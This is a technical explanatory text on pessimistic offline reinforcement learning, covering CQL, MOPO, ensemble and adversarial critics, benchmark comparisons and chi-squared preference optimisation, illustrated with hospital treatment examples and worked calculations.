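Pessimistic policy selection can maximise either the worst-case return over a set of possible environments or the worst-case improvement over the baseline, the policy already in use. The baseline scores zero on the second objective, so the best policy's score is never negative. If the true environment is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

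In an example from Petrik and colleagues with two plausible environments, the objectives favour different policies. The last column gives each policy's largest possible regret.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Worst return | Worst improvement over baseline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
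| Plan 1 or 2 with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximising the worst-case return selects plan 2. Neither plan guarantees an improvement over the baseline, because each only matches it in one environment. Choosing between the plans at random for each patient guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 and reduces the largest regret from 1 to 0.5, but it also lowers the worst-case return from 2 to 1.5. The guarantee applies to the average over patients, so some patients will still receive the plan that is worse in the true environment.

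The second objective also avoids a weakness of testing each policy separately. In another example, the new policy has a return of 11 in one environment and −9 in the other, while the baseline has 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both, but a test that compares its lower bound with the baseline's upper bound rejects it because −9 is less than 10. Most of the uncertainty affects both policies equally, so it should cancel, just as $\theta$ did when everyone received the new treatment.

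If the hospital knows exactly how patients fare under the baseline, the baseline's return is a constant, so the two objectives select the same policy, which can be found quickly. In general, finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement is NP-hard, even under the independence assumption that classical robust algorithms rely on.

Petrik and colleagues suggest an approximation that assumes the estimated transition probabilities are exact for the baseline's actions and uncertain for all others. In a simulated customer-service problem with few samples, this approximation improved on the baseline much more than the robust method did. Trusting the estimated model could produce a policy that performed far worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most settings of a battery-trading problem, though those results average only five runs.

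The approximation has no proof of safety. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the approximation ignores all uncertainty and becomes the standard batch method. It therefore suits a ward with a fixed protocol and many records of following it better than one where the doctors vary their treatments.

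## Neural-network versions and what remains of the guarantee

The bounds so far depend on quantities an analyst can compute from the records, such as counts, distances between states, or the amount of data in each direction of a fixed feature space. Neural networks are useful when the state is a camera image or the positions of dozens of robot joints, but in these cases no state occurs twice, so every count is 0 or 1. A network also learns its own features during training, so no fixed matrix measures how much data each direction has.

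A version space, the set of value functions that fit the records, does not help either. A small network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. With a million transitions from the ward, the threshold in Xie and colleagues' proof would be about 308,000, or about 2,200 with their constant of 139 replaced by 1. No squared Bellman error on the ward can exceed 100, so with either threshold the data would not rule out any function. Counting weights exaggerates how flexible a trained network is, but Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, note that tight error bounds for neural networks are notoriously hard to get.

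In most of machine learning, a held-out test can replace such a bound. For example, 10,000 labelled images are enough to measure a classifier's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. Jiang and Xie explain that this doesn't work for tasks with many steps. The records don't include the correct value of each treatment to check the estimates against, and testing a policy by importance sampling may take exponentially many trajectories.

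### Penalties for uncertainty and penalties for departure

Buckman and colleagues divide pessimistic methods into two families. Uncertainty-aware methods subtract more where the data say less. *Proximal* methods subtract more the further a policy departs from the behaviour policy. At each state, the proximal penalty is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\hat\pi_b)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat\pi_b$ is the recorded behaviour and TV, the *total variation distance*, is the share of probability that the policy moves to other actions.

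They derive this penalty from an uncertainty-aware one:

1. Write the uncertainty about a policy as the uncertainty about the behaviour policy plus a difference that arises where the two choose different actions.
2. Drop the first part, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect the ranking.
3. In the second part, replace the uncertainty of each action by $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest error possible. Adding the uncertainty about later steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

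A proximal penalty is therefore an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as completely unknown. Suppose doctors give treatment A to 80% of patients and B to 20%, and a new policy always gives B. The new policy shifts 0.8 of the probability from A to B, so at $\gamma=0.9$ and full weight the penalty is 80, although no return exceeds 10. The penalty stays at 80 no matter how many records of B the hospital has.

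Buckman and colleagues note that the method already reduces to imitation when the weight $\alpha$ is $1-\gamma$, which is 0.1 here. Their proof needs $\alpha=1$ to remove the term for the worst overestimate, so the version with the full guarantee only copies the doctors. A smaller weight allows improvement but loses part of the guarantee. With a fixed weight, the method may also miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Their gridworld experiments, with up to 200,000 transitions, agreed with these predictions.

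"The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization" concludes that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better than proximal ones. This holds if the uncertainty estimate is valid, but according to the paper, the only valid estimate available for neural networks in 2020 was the trivial one. Later methods that use a sharper estimate have to show that it bounds the error.

### Conservative Q-learning

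Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating uncertainty. Their method, CQL, adds two terms to the usual regression. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, it minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_D\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat Q(s',\pi)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the data and $\hat Q$ the estimate from the round before. The first term lowers the values of actions that the policy would take. The second raises the values of recorded actions, and the third fits the Bellman targets.

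If the value function is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{average target}-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

Here is the result for the two treatments with $\alpha=1$ and a policy that gives B to 60% of patients:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' share | 80% | 20% |
| Policy's share | 40% | 60% |
| Average target | 5 | 6 |
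| Adjustment | +0.5 | −2 |
| CQL value | 5.5 | 4 |

The value of A goes up, so CQL does not give a lower bound for every action. But the policy's average value, which the theorem concerns, falls from 5.6 to 4.6. Without the second term, the adjustments would be −0.5 and −3, so both values would fall, and the average would fall by 2 instead of 1.

The average reduction is $\alpha$ times

$$\chi^2(\pi,\hat\pi_b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

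which statisticians call the *chi-squared divergence*. Kumar and colleagues prove that choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is the same as maximising the return in the estimated environment minus a multiple of this divergence. CQL is therefore a proximal method, even though it never fits a model of the behaviour policy. If later decisions stay fixed, the best policy in the example at $\alpha=1$ gives B to 28% of patients, however many records there are.

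### When the CQL value is a lower bound

The theorem for a fixed policy requires $\alpha$ to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error. In every recorded state, it must satisfy

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{\chi^2(\pi,\hat\pi_b)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of records of the state, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C$ depends on the noise and the confidence level. More data reduce the required weight. But the closer the policy is to the doctors' own, the larger the weight must be. For the doctors' policy itself, no weight is enough, because its penalty is zero while its estimated value still contains sampling error.

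This makes it hard to choose $\alpha$ in advance, since $\alpha$ also determines which policy the method selects. If $C=1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$ in the example, then with 100 records of the state, no value of $\alpha$ selects a policy that meets the condition. With 10,000 records, any value between about 0.025 and 0.4 does. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimate may still be low enough when the condition fails.

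The theorem also assumes that the value function can represent every update exactly and that each action appears in the data for every recorded state. Data from a robot with continuous joint torques can't meet the second requirement, because a finite data set contains only finitely many of the possible torques. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to some very wide networks, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

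The full algorithm updates the policy along with the values, and its most common version replaces the first term with $\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth approximation of the maximum. The value remains a lower bound if the policy changes slowly enough. Ignoring sampling error, the new policy can differ from the one implied by the current values by at most the divergence divided by the largest ratio $\pi/\hat\pi_b$. In the example, this limit is 1/3. Kumar and colleagues therefore set the policy's learning rate to 10% or 30% of the value network's. They tune $\alpha$ automatically on robot tasks and fix it by hand for Atari games, so the theorem doesn't set it in either case.

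For neural networks, the CQL value is a lower bound only under conditions that the user can't verify. Kumar and colleagues checked the bound by running the learned policies on a simulated hopping robot. The table gives the predicted value minus the true return, which is negative when the prediction is a valid lower bound. The ensembles use the lowest estimate among several networks.

| Data | CQL | CQL without the second term | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 20 |
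|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

This is good evidence that CQL can prevent runaway overestimates, and the second term makes the bound tighter. But the test covers one robot, and because it averages over states, individual values may still be too high. A hospital could not repeat the test without using the policy on patients.

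### MOPO and its penalised reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from a learned model of the environment instead of a value function. This lets the policy visit states outside the data if the model seems accurate there. The method works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the records. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Simulate short runs with these networks, starting from recorded states.
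3. Replace each simulated reward $r$ by $\tilde r=r-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates the model's error.
4. Train the policy on recorded and simulated transitions with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The theory rests on an exact formula for the error in the return. If $\hat T$ is the model, $T$ the true environment and $V^\pi$ the policy's true value function, then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}V^\pi(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T}V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

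The outer expectation follows the policy's path in the model. At each step, the bracket gives the error from drawing the next state from the model instead of the real environment. If $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma$ times the size of the bracket everywhere, subtracting it from the rewards gives a valid lower bound on the return. Yu and colleagues call such a $u$ an *admissible error estimator*. They prove that

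$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\Big(J(\pi)-2\lambda\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}[u(s_t,a_t)]\Big).$$

This has the same form as the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration, except that it adds up the penalties along the comparator's path in the model.

To see how accurate the model must be, let $u$ be the share of probability that it gives to the wrong next states. With error measured this way, $\lambda$ on the ward is $0.9\times10=9$. If $u$ is 5% at every step, the daily penalty is 0.45 and the guarantee is only that the loss is at most 9 out of 10. If $u$ is 1%, the limit is 1.8.

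This measure makes the bound vacuous for a deterministic robot, because a predicted position that is off by a millimetre has no overlap with the true position and $u$ takes its largest value. Yu and colleagues also consider measuring the distance between the two positions, which makes the penalty resemble the one Fonteneau and colleagues apply to jumps. Yu and colleagues prefer the overlap measure because the distance measure requires a limit on how fast the value function can change, and this limit is generally impossible to verify.

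### What MOPO measures in practice

The implementation sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This estimator is not admissible, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. Many later accounts describe the penalty differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, says that methods of this type typically use disagreement between the networks.

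The two measures can rank treatments in opposite ways. Suppose three networks predict a patient's blood pressure after each of two treatments:

| | Often recorded, variable effect | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 99, 100, 101 | 90, 110, 130 |
| Predicted standard deviation, all networks | 15 | 5 |
| MOPO's original penalty | 15 | 5 |
| Disagreement between the means | 0.8 | 16.3 |

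A predicted standard deviation mainly reflects how variable the outcome is, and that variability does not shrink as records are added. Disagreement between the predicted means is a more direct sign of missing data. In a test by Ni and colleagues with one recorded and one unrecorded action, this disagreement was about ten times larger for the unrecorded action. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers tried several other ensemble measures in MOPO.

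None of these measures is known to be an upper bound on the error, so MOPO's penalised return is a heuristic score in practice. The user chooses $\lambda$ and needs a larger value if $u$ understates the error. The approach can still be useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to real robots with a penalty for the model's lack of knowledge.

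### Taking the lowest of many estimates

A simpler method trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in the Bellman targets and when improving the policy. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, call this SAC-N, after soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard method they modify. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their minimum is on average about

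$$m-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\Big)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. Taking the minimum therefore turns the optimiser's curse around. For the ten equally good drugs with a true value of 5, the lowest estimate would average about 3.5.

| Networks | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60σ |
| 10 | 1.56σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
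| 500 | 3.03σ |

The penalty grows very slowly with the number of networks, and going from 10 to 500 doesn't quite double it. The difference in penalty between recorded and unrecorded actions grows in the same proportion. In tests on a simulated running robot, An and colleagues found that both the spread and the penalty were much larger for random actions than for recorded ones. Unlike CQL, the method can leave an unrecorded action nearly unpenalised if all the networks give it similar values.

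The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. If they all extrapolate from healthier patients, they may all estimate drug B's value at about 8 for patients with failing kidneys, with a spread of only 0.3. Even the lowest of 500 estimates would then be about 7.1, well above drug B's true value of 2 and drug A's value of 5. The probability that the minimum is a lower bound on the true value is unknown for any ensemble size, so the output is a heuristic.

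An and colleagues needed 500 networks for stable learning on the medium-quality data for the hopping robot. This fits with Kumar and colleagues' finding that an ensemble of 20 overestimated values by 885,000 on the same kind of data. An and colleagues trace the problem to networks whose values respond similarly to changes in the action. If the networks give similar values at a recorded action and have nearly parallel slopes there, they also give similar values at some unrecorded actions nearby.

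When the networks' value estimates have similar slopes with respect to the action, their disagreement is provably small in at least one direction. Suppose actions have three dimensions, ten networks have slopes of length 1, and the lowest cosine similarity between any two slopes is 0.99. Then, in some direction, moving 0.5 from the recorded action gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.03 across the ten estimates, although the estimates may change by up to 0.5 along other directions. Taking the minimum of the ten estimates therefore hardly penalises actions in that direction.

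Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that pushes the networks' slopes apart, and it needs only about a tenth as many networks. The added term strengthens the penalty near the data, so EDAC discourages departures from recorded actions more effectively. But part of the spread now comes from this term, so a large spread is no longer just a sign of missing data, and the minimum is no closer to a proven bound.

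### ATAC's adversarial critic

ATAC, the neural version of Bellman-consistent pessimism, trains a second network to find an unfavourable value function. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng et al., 2022) describes this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the *actor* (the policy network) moves first and the *critic* (the value function network) responds.

For a policy $\pi$, the critic looks for the function $f$ that minimises

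$$\mathbb E_D\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal E(f,\pi),$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\mathcal E$ is the squared Bellman error. The first term is the policy's apparent advantage over the doctors, and the second keeps the critic consistent with the records. The actor then maximises the first term against the critic's response.

This score measures improvement over the behaviour policy, much like the worst-case improvement that Petrik and colleagues maximise. If the records follow the doctors' own path, the true improvement is

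$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_D\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The true value function $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, so if the critic can represent it, the critic's minimum is no higher than the expectation on the right. The first term divided by $1-\gamma$ is therefore a lower bound on the improvement. The doctors' own policy always scores zero, so with unlimited data the highest-scoring policy is at least as good as theirs for any $\beta\ge0$. This is valuable to a hospital that doesn't know how to set $\beta$. With $\beta=0$, the critic doesn't have to fit the rewards, and the actor learns to imitate the doctors.

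The theoretical version of ATAC assumes a procedure that always finds the critic's minimum. The practical version updates the actor and critic networks in small steps, with the critic learning faster, and uses a modified Bellman error to keep training stable. If the critic stops before reaching the minimum, the score may be too high, so the score from a practical training run is a heuristic. The theoretical score is a bound, but it relies on assumptions about the critic that are hard to verify.

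### Benchmark results

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of recorded data sets from simulated tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "mixed" data include everything a policy did during training until it reached a certain level of performance. The table combines the 2020 results of Kumar and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues. SAC is the standard method, and MBPO, which has no penalty, is the model-based method that MOPO modifies.

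| Robot and data | SAC | Imitation | CQL | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| Runner, mixed | −2.4 | 38.4 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| Walker, medium | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 111.0 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

SAC fails on all but the random data, which fits the theory that standard methods need broad coverage. CQL works well on narrow data. On the medium and expert data, it only matches imitation for the hopper but clearly beats it for the other two robots. Adding the penalty to MBPO raised the average score in 11 of Yu and colleagues' 12 settings and lowered it in the last row of the table. Some of these differences are uncertain because scores from repeated runs often varied by 20 points or more.

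Yu and colleagues also tested whether the policy could perform well when the task required it to depart from its data. They took records of a robot that had learned to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for MBPO. In a second task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO reached 2,531 and MBPO 14. A penalty for model error can therefore allow large departures from the behaviour policy, even when the penalty is heuristic.

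Kumar and colleagues' table probably contains a copying error in the row for the walker with medium and expert data, where the scores for all five competing methods are identical to those for the walker with mixed data. For example, the row lists 0.9 for BRAC-v, an earlier method that penalises departures from the behaviour policy, whereas Yu and colleagues list 66.6 and credit the same benchmark paper. With the scores that Yu and colleagues list, CQL's 98.7 would still be the highest, but it would be about 1.5 times the next best score instead of almost 9 times.

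More recent results are less favourable to strong pessimism. Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a method without explicit pessimism on 33 data sets. It performed about as well overall as leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce excessive pessimism by using several recorded steps in each value update. They report consistently better results on D4RL than methods that use one step. Both are the researchers' own comparisons, so differences in code and tuning effort may account for part of the gains.

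How pessimism is distributed may also matter more than how much is applied. Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks on deliberately lowered values for a robot arm and tested them with the arm in new positions. When they lowered the values in a way that respected the task's rotational symmetry, performance stayed close to optimal even with reductions ten times the highest return. When the reductions broke the symmetry, larger ones made performance worse. Their proof covers only infinitely wide networks, but the experiments used networks of ordinary width.

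### Fitting language models to recorded preferences

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on a fixed set of human preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the behaviour policy. Training can wrongly favour responses that look good only because the data contain few like them.

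*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method, limits how far the new model moves from the reference model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the new model. The logarithm makes this penalty weak for responses that are rare under the reference model. If the new model raises a response's probability from one in a million to 10%, the response adds only about 1.2 to the KL divergence, but about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in CQL.

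The larger penalty fits the possible error better. For an estimated reward $\hat r$ and true reward $r$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|\hat r-r|\big]\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}.$$

The error under the new model is at most the typical error on the data multiplied by a factor that depends on the divergence. A departure penalty can therefore be a nontrivial uncertainty estimate if its weight shrinks along with the average error on the data.

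Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this into *chi-squared preference optimisation*. They replace $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in DPO's loss with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}+\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises both the KL and chi-squared divergences. They prove a guarantee under single-policy coverage. With a suitable penalty weight, the learned policy falls short of a given comparator $\pi_c$ by at most the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $C=1+\chi^2(\pi_c,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how well the data cover that comparator.

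The proof assumes that human preferences follow a standard statistical model, that the rewards implied by the candidate models are bounded, and that one of the candidates solves the penalised problem exactly. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For a large neural network, developers can't verify that any candidate solves the problem exactly, so the guarantee is again conditional.

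## Where cautious policies lose return

The central inequality limits how much a pessimistic method can lose, but the loss can still be substantial. If the data contain too few records of a better treatment, a cautious hospital keeps using the worse one and loses some return with every patient.

### The two-action example in reverse

If B had 20 records instead of 5 in the earlier example with two actions, still with an average reward of 0.90, its lower bound would be about 0.596. A's is 0.657, so the pessimistic method would pick A. If both averages are exactly right, B is better by 0.20, and the pessimistic method would get 0.20 less reward per patient than a standard batch method, which would pick B.

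If B's advantage is smaller, the pessimistic method needs more records to switch, but staying with A also costs less.

| B's average reward | Loss per patient from picking A | Records of B needed to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 32 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 91 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 214 |
| 0.72 | 0.02 | 466 |

This is consistent with the guarantee, which only limits the loss to 0.304, the amount by which the bound understates B.

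The bound is also much more conservative than this choice requires. Suppose each treatment either succeeds or fails, B's true success rate is 90%, and A's recorded average is 0.70. With 20 records for B, its average is above A's in about 99% of data sets. But the pessimistic method picks B only if all 20 patients recovered, which happens 12% of the time. Its expected loss is about 0.18 per patient, compared with about 0.002 for the standard method.

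If B's true success rate were only 30%, the standard method would rarely choose it, because B's average would exceed 0.70 in only about one data set in 23,000. The risk of choosing a bad treatment comes from having many alternatives. If the hospital compared A with 1,000 treatments that each had a 50% success rate and 20 records, about 21 of them would have averages above 0.70, and the standard method would pick one of those.

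Mistakes due to caution are also harder to discover. If the hospital adopts a bad treatment, the next patients' outcomes will show it. But if it stays with A when B is better, it gets no new records of B and may never learn of the mistake.

### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare pessimistic, standard and optimistic rules on problems with one state and $k$ actions. Action $i$ has a fixed number of records $n_i$ and an average recorded reward $\hat\mu_i$. Each rule picks the action with the highest value of

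$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

The rule is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative and optimistic if it is positive. At $\alpha=0$ it is the standard rule, which Xiao and colleagues call *greedy*.

They prove that all three rules are *minimax optimal*, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction. This means no other rule has a much smaller loss on its worst problem. The worst-case loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest action. More records of the other actions don't help in the worst case, because the rarest action could be either the best or the worst.

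For example, suppose each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Action A has a mean reward of 0.5 and 10,000 records. Action B has four records, and its mean reward is either 0 or 1. The table shows each rule's expected loss.

| Rule | B's mean is 0 | B's mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic ($\alpha=-2$) | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Standard ($\alpha=0$) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Optimistic ($\alpha=2$) | 0.42 | 0.001 |

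The standard rule has the smallest worst-case loss on this pair of problems. The three rules still count as equally good under the theorem, which does not distinguish between losses this close.

Xiao and colleagues also derive upper bounds on each rule's loss. The pessimistic rule's bound is small only if some good action has many records. The optimistic rule's bound is small only if every action worse than some good one has many records, but the good action itself may have few. The standard rule's bound is small only if both conditions hold for the same good action. Optimism therefore does best when doctors have often used the bad treatments and rarely the good ones, as with a new drug that is better than everything in the records.

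Such cases are unusual if the well-recorded actions are chosen at random. Suppose $m$ of the $k$ actions have unlimited records and the others have one each. The pessimistic bound is then smaller than the optimistic one unless the well-recorded actions are the $m$ worst. The chance that the pessimistic bound is smaller is 50% with two actions, one of them well recorded, and 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well recorded.

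This comparison is between upper bounds, so Xiao and colleagues checked the actual losses in simulations. With 100 actions, the pessimistic rule did best when the data consisted mostly of the best action or mostly of the tenth best. The optimistic rule did best when the best action, or the ten best, were rare and all the others were common. With two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best quickly approached 100%.

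No rule comes close to the best possible loss on every problem. To prove this, Xiao and colleagues exclude rules with a poor worst case, and then compare a rule's loss on each problem with the smallest loss that any remaining rule achieves there. For every rule, there is a problem where this ratio is at least

$$\frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\min}+4}\,e^{\beta^2/4+\beta\sqrt{n_{\min}}/4},$$

where $\beta$ is larger if the exclusion is more lenient. At $\beta=1$, the ratio is at least 15 with 100 records of the rarest action and about 3,500 with 1,000.

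Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that is optimal on one problem has an arbitrarily larger loss than necessary on another. This is true of the ratio between the two losses, but the losses themselves can be negligible. In their construction with 100 records, even the standard rule's loss is below one in a million. Differences that would matter to a hospital, such as a loss of 0.42 instead of 0.001, arise when the rare action has only a few records.

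### A criterion that favours pessimism

Pessimism has an advantage under a criterion that weights each problem by its difficulty. Xiao and colleagues divide a rule's loss by the error in predicting the best action's value from the data, even when the analyst knows which action is best. This error is their measure of difficulty. The ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for the pessimistic rule, where $n$ is the total number of records, but it can exceed this limit by any factor for the other two rules.

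In the example with 10,000 records for A and four for B, A's average is typically off by about 0.008 and B's by about 0.4. If we divide each loss by the error for the better action, the largest ratio is about 1 for the pessimistic rule, 10 for the standard rule and 52 for the optimistic rule.

This criterion weights losses most heavily on problems where the best action has many records, so choosing it is partly a decision about which problems matter. A hospital that suspects its best treatment has few records has little reason to choose this criterion.

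Xiao and colleagues present their results as a challenge to claims by Buckman and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues that pessimism is the optimal choice. The results refute the idea that worst-case loss alone favours pessimism when the numbers of records are fixed. They are consistent with the central inequality. Xiao and colleagues prove a version of it in a footnote, call it a folklore result and note that it holds for any choice based on data. The results are also consistent with Jin and colleagues' optimality result, which compares the loss with the uncertainty along the best policy's path and so also weights problems by their difficulty.

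### Gridworld and MinAtar experiments

Buckman and colleagues tested their predictions on tasks with many states. They used an 8-by-8 grid with four possible moves, where one move in five goes in a random direction. They tested imitation, a standard method, an uncertainty-aware method and a proximal method, which penalises departures from the recorded behaviour.

In one experiment, each data set had 2,000 transitions, an average of about eight for each of the 256 state-action pairs. The policy that produced the data ranged from fully random to optimal. In another, the data came from an optimal policy modified to take a random action half the time, and the number of transitions ranged from 1 to 200,000. The results are averages over 1,000 trials.

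For pairs without records, the experimenters drew a reward at random between 0 and 1. These rewards average 0.5, below the true average of 0.75, so the standard method underestimated these pairs on average. It could still go wrong by choosing pairs whose random rewards happened to be high, even without a regression that extrapolated badly.

Buckman and colleagues report that the trends in their experiments agreed with their theorems. According to the theorems, the standard method should do badly on data from a nearly deterministic policy and improve as the data become more random or more plentiful. With enough data, both the standard and the uncertainty-aware method should approach the best possible return, so the advantage of caution disappears. The researchers chose the penalty weights by a small manual search, so the cautious methods did not use the margins that the theorems require.

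The other experiments used four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Each data set had 500,000 transitions, collected by policies that ranged from near-optimal to random. The only pessimistic method tested, a proximal one, imitated near-optimal data well and improved somewhat on more random data. The standard method did badly on near-optimal data but well on fully random data.

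Pessimism failed most clearly in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. When the data mixed good and random actions, the standard method was close to optimal, while the pessimistic method hardly improved on imitation. Such data includes both a good player's actions and the results of acting differently.

The neural-network results are less certain than the grid results. Each setting had three trials, and Buckman and colleagues tuned the methods on a different game, Breakout. They also observed that a policy's performance often changed wildly from one update to the next, so the results partly depend on when training stops.

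### Why some penalties never fade

Freeway also fits a general weakness of proximal methods, whose penalty does not shrink as records accumulate. Buckman and colleagues derive a formula for the best policy under this penalty that shows how it can block an improvement even with unlimited data. In each state, compare the value of each treatment with the highest value. If the difference is less than

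$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

the treatment keeps the share it has in the records. If the difference is larger, its whole share moves to the best treatment. The reason is that moving a share $x$ from one treatment to another gains $x$ times the difference in value and adds $x\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the penalty.

Suppose the doctors give treatment A to 80% of patients and B to 20%, and later rewards are discounted with $\gamma=0.9$. A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. With $\alpha=0.02$, the formula gives a threshold of 2. The difference of 1 is below it, so the hospital keeps giving A to 80% of patients, even if a difference of exactly 1 is estimated from a million records. With $\alpha=0.005$, the threshold is 0.5 and everyone gets B.

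A weight that shrinks as the data grow would solve this problem. But Buckman and colleagues argue that how fast it shrinks must be derived from an uncertainty estimate, and an analyst who has such an estimate can use it directly.

### The best average and the best guarantee

Even a perfect lower bound may be the wrong thing to maximise. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible environment. The records turn it into a *posterior*, which gives more probability to environments that explain them well. The analyst then chooses the policy with the highest average return under the posterior instead of the highest guaranteed return:

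$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big],$$

where $P(M\mid D)$ is the posterior.

Suppose 18 of 20 patients recovered with treatment B, and the analyst's prior treats all success rates as equally likely. The posterior mean of B's success rate is then about 0.86, and the probability that B is better than treatment A, which has a 70% success rate, is about 97%. The Bayesian analyst picks B, but the pessimistic method still picks A.

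Averaging over a posterior also partly protects against the optimiser's curse. In Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions, a bad action can have a perfect average because its only recorded reward was 1. With the same uniform prior, its posterior mean is only two thirds, while the good action's posterior mean is about 0.99, so the Bayesian analyst picks the good action without using a penalty.

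This protection depends on the prior being accurate. If the prior wrongly assumed that most untested treatments work 99.9% of the time, the analyst would pick a bad one. Pessimistic methods also depend on assumptions, but they don't require the analyst to assign a probability to every environment.

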